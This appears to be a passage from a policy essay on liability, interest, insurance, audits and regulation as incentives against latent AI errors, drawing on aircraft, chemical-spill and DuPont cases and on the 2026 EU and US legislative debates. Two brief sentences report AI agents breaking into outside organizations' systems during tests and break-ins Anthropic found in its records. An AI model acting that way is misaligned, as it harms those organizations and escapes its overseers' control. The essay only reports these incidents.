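Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which they say cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also boosted sales of homebuilt planes, which have more accidents. Opponents of the 1994 law blamed the fall in sales on other economic changes.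 If they were partly right, liability caused fewer of the extra accidents than the estimate implies.

A hospital might similarly keep an outdated diagnostic tool if liability costs made the new version too expensive. This is most likely with software built into a scanner or installed on the hospital's own computers, because developers can update cloud models themselves.

Some businesses that deploy AI can take precautions, as pilots can. A hospital that expects no compensation from the developer can test a tool on its own patients, watch for errors and avoid using it for risky cases. A patient can't adjust the alert threshold of a sepsis model, and a job applicant usually can't choose which software reads the application. If a law took away their right to sue, they would lose compensation without being able to protect themselves much better. The aircraft results therefore support limiting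 what a capable deployer can recover from a developer more than they support limiting what a patient can recover.

Unlike a pilot, who is usually on board when the plane crashes, a hospital doesn't share the physical risk when its tools fail. If a sepsis-detection tool misses a case, the patient is injured. The hospital has a financial reason to check the tool only if it expects to pay for the harm or lose patients over it.

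The delay in the aircraft studies also differs from the one at DuPont. A plane may crash decades after its sale, but people know about the crash the same day. Such a crash is more like the roof that collapses under snow than the biased loan model. The studies therefore offer little evidence about harm that stays hidden after it happens.

### Strict liability and chemical spills

Research on chemical spills deals with liability in general rather than delayed liability specifically. Many states passed their own versions of the Superfund law for hazardous waste sites that the federal program did not cover. In 1987, 27 states imposed strict liability in these laws, and by 1995, 40 did. The other states mostly relied on negligence.

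*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compared the number of spills across states from 1987 to 1995. States with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than the size of their industries and other factors would predict. The difference remained for ammonia and chlorine, but for one group of industrial solvents it disappeared once Alberini and Austin accounted for the types of industry in each state.

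Firm size also mattered. In states with strict liability, having 1% more plants with fewer than 20 workers was associated with about 1.1% more acid spills, while the number of larger plants had no clear association with spills. In states that relied on negligence, acid spills rose with the number of larger plants instead. One would expect this pattern if many small firms are judgment-proof.

Larger companies might also have handed dangerous work to small ones, as Alberini and Austin suggested in the version described earlier. But small plants made up about two-thirds of all plants under both kinds of law, and their share rose only from 67% to 70% over the whole period. In the final version, published in 2002, Alberini and Austin concluded more cautiously that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes but had not necessarily become more numerous because of the law.

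### Did the spills lead to the laws?

States with many spills had more reason to pass strict liability laws, which could explain the higher number of spills under those laws. In 1999 Alberini and Austin examined this possibility, using the number of people injured in spills as their measure.

In a direct comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as states without it. Allowing for permanent differences between states reduced the gap to about 40%. A further adjustment modelled why states adopted strict liability, using factors such as past spills, past injuries and the size of local industries. This reversed the result, and strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half. The 2002 version also concluded that strict liability made spills less frequent and less severe.

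That conclusion is plausible but not firmly established, because it depends heavily on the adjustment. A state with many injuries one year will probably have many the next under either law, so past injuries are a poor way to separate the law's effect from the state's existing problems. Alberini and Austin also found that injuries fell by about 2% for each year after a state adopted strict liability. But that calculation did not account for nationwide changes from year to year, so some of the decline could have happened without the law.

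Differences among the strict-liability states fit the theory better. Some could impose punitive damages on uncooperative polluters, and some could make polluters compensate victims. In the 1998 study, each of these powers was associated with about a fifth fewer acid spills. This suggests that firms take more care when they expect to pay more, though the states may have differed in other ways.

These were sudden spills, which people often notice quickly. The same law might have quite a different effect on waste that seeps into groundwater for 20 years. For AI, the spill studies are most useful as evidence about small firms. A strict rule may lead a large developer to test its model more carefully but have little effect on a start-up that could never pay a large claim.

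The spill studies also show that comparisons of AI laws could easily mislead. If the states with the most complaints about hiring software adopt strict liability first, strict liability will appear to increase discrimination even if it reduces it. Better record-keeping and disclosure rules in those states could make the comparison more misleading, because they would reveal errors that other states never count.

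The EU directive might allow a better comparison because it doesn't cover products launched before its start date. Researchers could compare those products with slightly newer ones, although developers may have timed some launches to avoid the new rules. Early results could still miss most of the harm from latent errors.

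## Ways to strengthen the incentive

Most proposals to strengthen the incentive address a single weakness, such as discounting or insolvency, and several would achieve much more together than alone.

### Interest from the date of harm

Courts can offset the benefit of paying late by awarding prejudgment interest, which compensates a claimant for the time before the judgment. In the earlier loan example, a biased model cost an applicant $10,000, and the lender paid the same amount ten years later, when it was worth less than half as much. With interest at 8% a year, compounded, the lender would owe about $22,000 and would save nothing by waiting.

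US courts seldom award interest in this form. Shapira and Zingales explain that most state legislatures cap it and most courts add only simple interest. Over 25 years at 8%, $10,000 would grow to $30,000 with simple interest and to about $70,000 with compound interest. The law that applied in the DuPont litigation also required claimants to show that they had wanted to settle all along and that DuPont had never considered it, though a defendant can always claim that it did.

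Shapira and Zingales would make it easier for victims to get interest on damages, compound that interest and set the rate at the company's own cost of debt, because a victim who waits for payment is in effect lending the company money. Unlike ordinary lenders, victims can't protect themselves by restricting the company's dividends, so judges could limit dividends and share buybacks while the case is pending.

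The proposal is mainly meant to stop defendants from dragging out lawsuits. DuPont paid its largest settlement roughly 16 years after information about PFOA began to come out. Shapira and Zingales estimate that if its payments had come ten years earlier, a 7.4% chance of being caught, rather than 19%, would have been enough to justify the incinerator.

For latent errors, the date when prejudgment interest starts matters as much as the rate. Interest normally runs from the day the claim accrues, which under a discovery rule may be the day the victim learns of the error. It would then cover the lawsuit but not the years when the error was hidden. A statute could fix this by starting the interest on the date of the harm.

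Interest compensates the victim for the years when the firm had the use of the money instead. It isn't a penalty, though a firm could object to owing decades of interest on an error it knew nothing about. A more serious problem is that interest makes a claim larger without making the firm any more able to pay it.

### Longer deadlines for hidden harm

The European Union allows 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. It could extend that limit to injuries that appear immediately but have a hidden cause, which would let the stroke patient in the earlier example bring a claim. The AI LEAD Act would go further, because its four-year period would start only on discovery.

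The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. That could compensate more people, but it can't change how carefully firms acted in the past. Retroactive liability of this kind also helped drive insurers away from covering pollution.

An insurer that sells occurrence cover has to keep money aside until the last possible claim, so a policy with no deadline for claims is hard to price. A 25-year limit largely solves this problem, and it reduces deterrence only a little as long as firms discount late claims as heavily as they do now.

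The burden on small firms is harder to assess. If 20% of start-ups close each year, only about one in nine still exists after ten years, so a longer deadline would rarely cost a start-up anything. The survivors would have to insure old releases for longer, and a buyer might pay less for a company that could still face 25 years of claims. Exempting small firms would avoid these costs, but the people they harm would have no claim after ten years.

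### Insurance, bonds and funds

A longer deadline for suing is no use if the firm has closed. A government could require AI firms to carry insurance, but a firm could satisfy a simple mandate with a one-year claims-made policy and let it lapse before anyone discovered the error. To cover latent errors, the law would have to require occurrence policies or prepaid tail cover lasting perhaps 25 years. The insurer would have to pay even if the firm had closed, and could not add an AI exclusion later.

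Few insurers would want to sell such cover today, and if none did, the mandate would effectively ban the product. Experience with fuel tanks suggests starting with products that insurers can test, such as lending models and sepsis alerts.

With a bond, the developer would deposit money and get it back once the deadline for claims had passed, so the arrangement would not depend on an insurer's willingness to sell a policy. US coal companies post similar bonds before surface mining, to pay for restoring the land. An inspector can see whether a company has restored a hillside, but nobody can certify that an AI tool has left no hidden errors, so the developer's money would have to stay locked up until that deadline. If a $10 million deposit earns 3% and the firm could have earned 8% elsewhere, the bond costs $500,000 a year, which many start-ups couldn't afford.

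An industry fund could pay victims when no firm or insurer is left. Trout expects national compensation funds to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance. The US fund for oil spills, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Michigan's old fund for tank owners had the same flaw. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Lawmakers could tie each firm's levy to its safety test results, but an agency able to set such levies accurately could probably regulate the firms directly.

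Another option is to make the deployer answer for the developer. Under the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), if a developer is insolvent or a court can't reach it, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The bill would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Hospitals would then have a strong reason to choose suppliers that are likely to last, or to require suppliers to buy long tail cover. But a small hospital that chose badly could go bankrupt over a start-up's mistake.

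### Why a catastrophe mandate may miss small errors

Trout proposes a much narrower insurance mandate. It would apply only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models, and only to specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer, and could not use a captive insurer that it owns.

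Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they would charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that the market for cover well above $500 million would probably fail. Developers could respond by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to offer the cover jointly. Trout argues that either kind of insurer would have enough at stake to study the risk in advance.

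Trout thinks a broad insurance mandate for many developers and deployers, with limits of around $100 million, would achieve little. Insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims, while the largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives.

But most latent errors are too small for the narrow mandate. The dosing tool in the earlier example did $20 million of damage, which is 1% of Trout's suggested minimum cover. A catastrophe insurer would owe nothing for that damage and would have no reason to look for the error. Its engineers might test whether a model could help someone shut down a power grid, but that test wouldn't reveal that the model recommends slightly too much of a drug.

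The broad mandate would also work badly for latent errors, because insurers that wait for claims could be waiting for decades. A mandate for such errors would therefore have to specify tests as well as insurance coverage.

### What interest and guaranteed cover would add

The next table shows the expected liability share, S, from the earlier model if every discovered harm leads to a successful claim and interest matches the payer's discount rate. Guaranteed cover means that the firm pays an insurer, which discounts at 3% and is certain to survive, a premium that fully reflects the firm's own risk.

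| Reform | S at a mean latency of 8 years | S at a mean latency of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Deadline of 25 years instead of 10 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Interest from the date of harm | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Guaranteed cover | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Interest and guaranteed cover | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Interest, guaranteed cover and a 25-year deadline | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Only change: discovery twice as fast | 0.64 | 0.33 |

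In the hospital testing example, a year of testing was worthwhile under strict liability only if S was at least 0.60. At a mean latency of 8 years, interest alone leaves S just below that. With both interest and guaranteed cover, testing would save about $3.6 million and cost $3 million, so a hospital would do it if the insurer passed on at least 84% of the saving.

The longer deadline does little by itself, because firms give almost no weight to claims that arrive after ten years. Once interest and guaranteed cover make firms give weight to those claims again, extending the deadline raises S from 0.33 to 0.63 at the longer latency. Lawmakers who judged each reform separately might therefore reject the longer deadline, even though it would matter most once the other two were in place.

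At 8 years, doubling the speed of discovery strengthens the incentive as much as guaranteed cover does, and at 25 years it does so more. Unlike the financial reforms, it also stops the harm sooner. If half of all claims fail for lack of proof, every figure in the table halves, so even the full package gives only 0.48 at 8 years.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so the threat of damages afterward gives companies too little reason to prevent them. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging companies for these risks earlier, through punitive damages in cases where the harm was smaller.

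Suppose a developer's weak security creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 million. The same weakness has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a minor accident that the developer can pay for. If a court adds $500 million to the damages for the minor accident, the developer's expected cost rises by $10 million, which matches the expected loss from the catastrophe.

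*Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the proposal, explains that punitive damages now require malicious or reckless conduct and that no precedent bases them on harm that didn't happen. Changing this would probably require legislation. The extra damages would apply only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the larger risk. Otherwise, a developer might eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

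*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process and would give companies only a noisy signal about what to change. It proposes government insurance instead, with risk-based fees set by surveying experts, including those at the insured companies. In response to the legal objection, Weil argues that punitive damages already exist partly because ordinary damages can deter too little.

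Other proposals deal with very large losses. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests making all leading developers share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as US nuclear operators must after an accident at any reactor. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for harm from events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

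Hidden errors rarely produce a near miss that a court could punish. If an AI tool recommends an overdose and a pharmacist spots it before the patient takes it, nobody has an injury to sue over. If nobody spots it, it looks like an ordinary prescription. A biased lending model causes losses without any near misses, and applicants don't connect those losses with the model.

Punishment could also discourage developers from looking for near misses. Anthropic found the break-ins described earlier by reviewing its own records, and a developer that expected such a discovery to add $500 million to what it pays would have good reason not to look. In the comments on the summary, Weil concedes that the framework works poorly if developers expect warnings to be rare. It is therefore better suited to risks that cause frequent small accidents than to latent errors.

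### Finding errors sooner

CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the one US aviation uses. It considers this the cheapest of its four main proposals and the one the others depend on, because it would supply the loss data that insurers lack. Pilots can report mistakes to the aviation system confidentially and get some protection from penalties. Similar protection would encourage AI firms to report, but victims wouldn't learn anything from confidential reports. The law could protect the report from use in court and still require the firm to notify the people it harmed, although this wouldn't cover errors the firm hasn't found.

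An outside auditor can look for errors the firm has missed. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitment is voluntary and covers companies that build models and chips, but many latent errors appear only when a hospital or bank uses a model on its own patients or applicants.

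Weil worries mainly that developers usually choose and pay their auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could similarly shop around for a lenient credit rating. Supporters of private audits want governments to license auditors and revoke the licenses of any that are too lenient. Weil replies that a government with enough expertise to do this would hardly need private auditors. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the risk or hire someone to do it, and would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk.

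This works less well for latent errors, because Weil also expects policies to run for one year at a time. An insurer selling claims-made policies would have as little at stake as a paid auditor unless the policies included long-tail cover.

Sometimes people inside the firm already know about the harm. Scores of DuPont's scientists, lawyers and managers knew about PFOA's effects, but none of them reported the company to regulators. One later explained, "I shut my mouth." The lawyer who exposed DuPont learned of PFOA only because an employee of 3M, DuPont's supplier, had reported concerns to the regulator and 3M had then announced that it would stop making the chemical.

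Shapira and Zingales want to reward people who report pollution, as the United States already rewards people who report fraud against the government. A person who sues on the government's behalf in a fraud case normally receives at least 15% of the money recovered. That would be $4.5 million of a $30 million recovery, enough to make up for a lost job. A similar reward might have persuaded one of the Fujitsu employees who knew about Horizon's false losses to come forward. But rewards can also attract weak accusations, and they don't help when the developer's staff don't know about the error.

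Courts could also require a defendant to pay for research into the risk it created, a "knowledge remedy" that Shapira and Zingales support. For pollution, this can mean monitoring thousands of people for years. For a lending model, a court could order the lender to rerun old applications without the disputed input and contact everyone whose result changes. This would be cheap if the lender still had the records.

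They also suggest a tax on confidential settlements, since secrecy keeps other victims from learning about the same danger. This could matter a lot for AI, because one settlement may concern a model that hundreds of other deployers use. But confidentiality can protect a patient's privacy, so the tax would need exceptions.

Some victims never suspect that software was involved, and the most direct remedy is to notify people when an automated decision affects them. But many people ignore routine notices, and a vague notice could start the limitation period too early. A better rule would require a first notice that names the system and gives the main reasons for the decision, and a second notice if an audit later finds a fault. The law could state that only the second notice starts the limitation period.

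### Regulation before anyone is hurt

A regulator can require a precaution before any harm occurs, so the requirement's effect doesn't depend on a lawsuit 20 years later. Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation has an advantage over liability when injurers can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm is spread over many people or takes years to appear. Both problems are common with latent AI errors.

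Liability works better than regulation when firms know more than the regulator about the risks and the cost of reducing them. AI developers usually do, and regulators may depend on them for information. The US chemicals law of 1976 relied on companies to report the dangers of chemicals already in use. This gave DuPont, which also hired former regulators, a reason not to test PFOA further.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with scholars who see liability as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil thinks liability more directly addresses the basic problem that developers impose risks on other people. The argument is stronger for harms that victims can trace to a solvent firm than for harms that stay hidden.

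Regulators can require a hospital to test a tool on its own patients, keep the logs and publish how many cases the tool misses, even if they don't know how to build a safe model. Such rules also strengthen liability, because they produce evidence and help people discover harm sooner. But firms may do only what the rules require. The AI LEAD Act addresses this by treating a product that breaks a safety rule as defective, while letting courts find a product defective even if it complied.

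Shapira and Zingales would require proof of safety in advance only for chemicals that never break down. The nearest AI equivalent would be stricter testing for tools whose mistakes outlast the next update, such as tools that write medical records or design buildings. Europe's stricter approach to chemicals has not yet worked well against persistent ones, partly because of industry lobbying.

### Whether longer liability would deter useful AI

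Liability can discourage AI that does more good than harm. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses 10 strokes a year that doctors would have caught, but catches 30 that they would have missed. A strictly liable developer pays for the 10 it misses and earns nothing directly from the 30 it catches. It will offer the tool only if hospitals pay enough to cover the claims, and hospitals may not pay that much if the benefit goes mainly to patients.

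CSIS argues that uninsurable liability could slow the adoption of AI, and gives an example from shipping. In 2012, the United States and Europe kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their liability insurance, which nearly all major oil ports require. CSIS also cites figures from the insurance firm Testudo showing that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025.

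This evidence shows that insurance can control an industry and that insurers have reason to worry, but not how much AI adoption would fall if claims could arrive later. Most firms can use AI without proving they are insured for it, and the growth in lawsuits started from a very low number. The fall in small aircraft sales, described earlier, is more relevant evidence, though its causes are disputed.

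Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it is supposed to protect worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. Abraham and Sharkey are more optimistic. They expect the insurance market to meet the need for AI cover, as it has for earlier kinds of liability. That may take a while for latent errors, since insurers so far prefer one-year claims-made policies. Weil responds to the cost argument that insurance is working as intended when a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for a risky practice. This is convincing only if the premium reflects the real risk and not just the insurer's uncertainty.

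### The legislative debate in late 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, so it could have helped people who lost a job or a loan, whom the product liability directive doesn't cover.

In October 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake." Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of them not yet in force. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links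 the renewed interest to incidents in which AI agents got into outside organizations' systems during tests. Those incidents came to light within months, so a law written in response to them might not deal with errors that stay hidden for years.

In the United States, some proposals would widen liability and others would limit what states can do. The AI LEAD Act is unusually relevant to latent errors because it counts financial injury as harm, so a rejected borrower might have a claim. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

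In June, two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. How far such provisions would limit late claims depends on their wording. A patient's ordinary negligence claim would survive if Congress overrode only state statutes about AI, but might not if it also overrode rules made by state courts.

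The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. States have disagreed about how much legal protection an audit should give. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability failed in 2026. Connecticut approved a pilot in which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it.

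Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Starting in January, they plan to pursue bills on independent testing and consumer protection, and they may also clarify when AI companies are liable, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They had not identified a specific bill when the article was published, and President Trump could veto whatever they pass.
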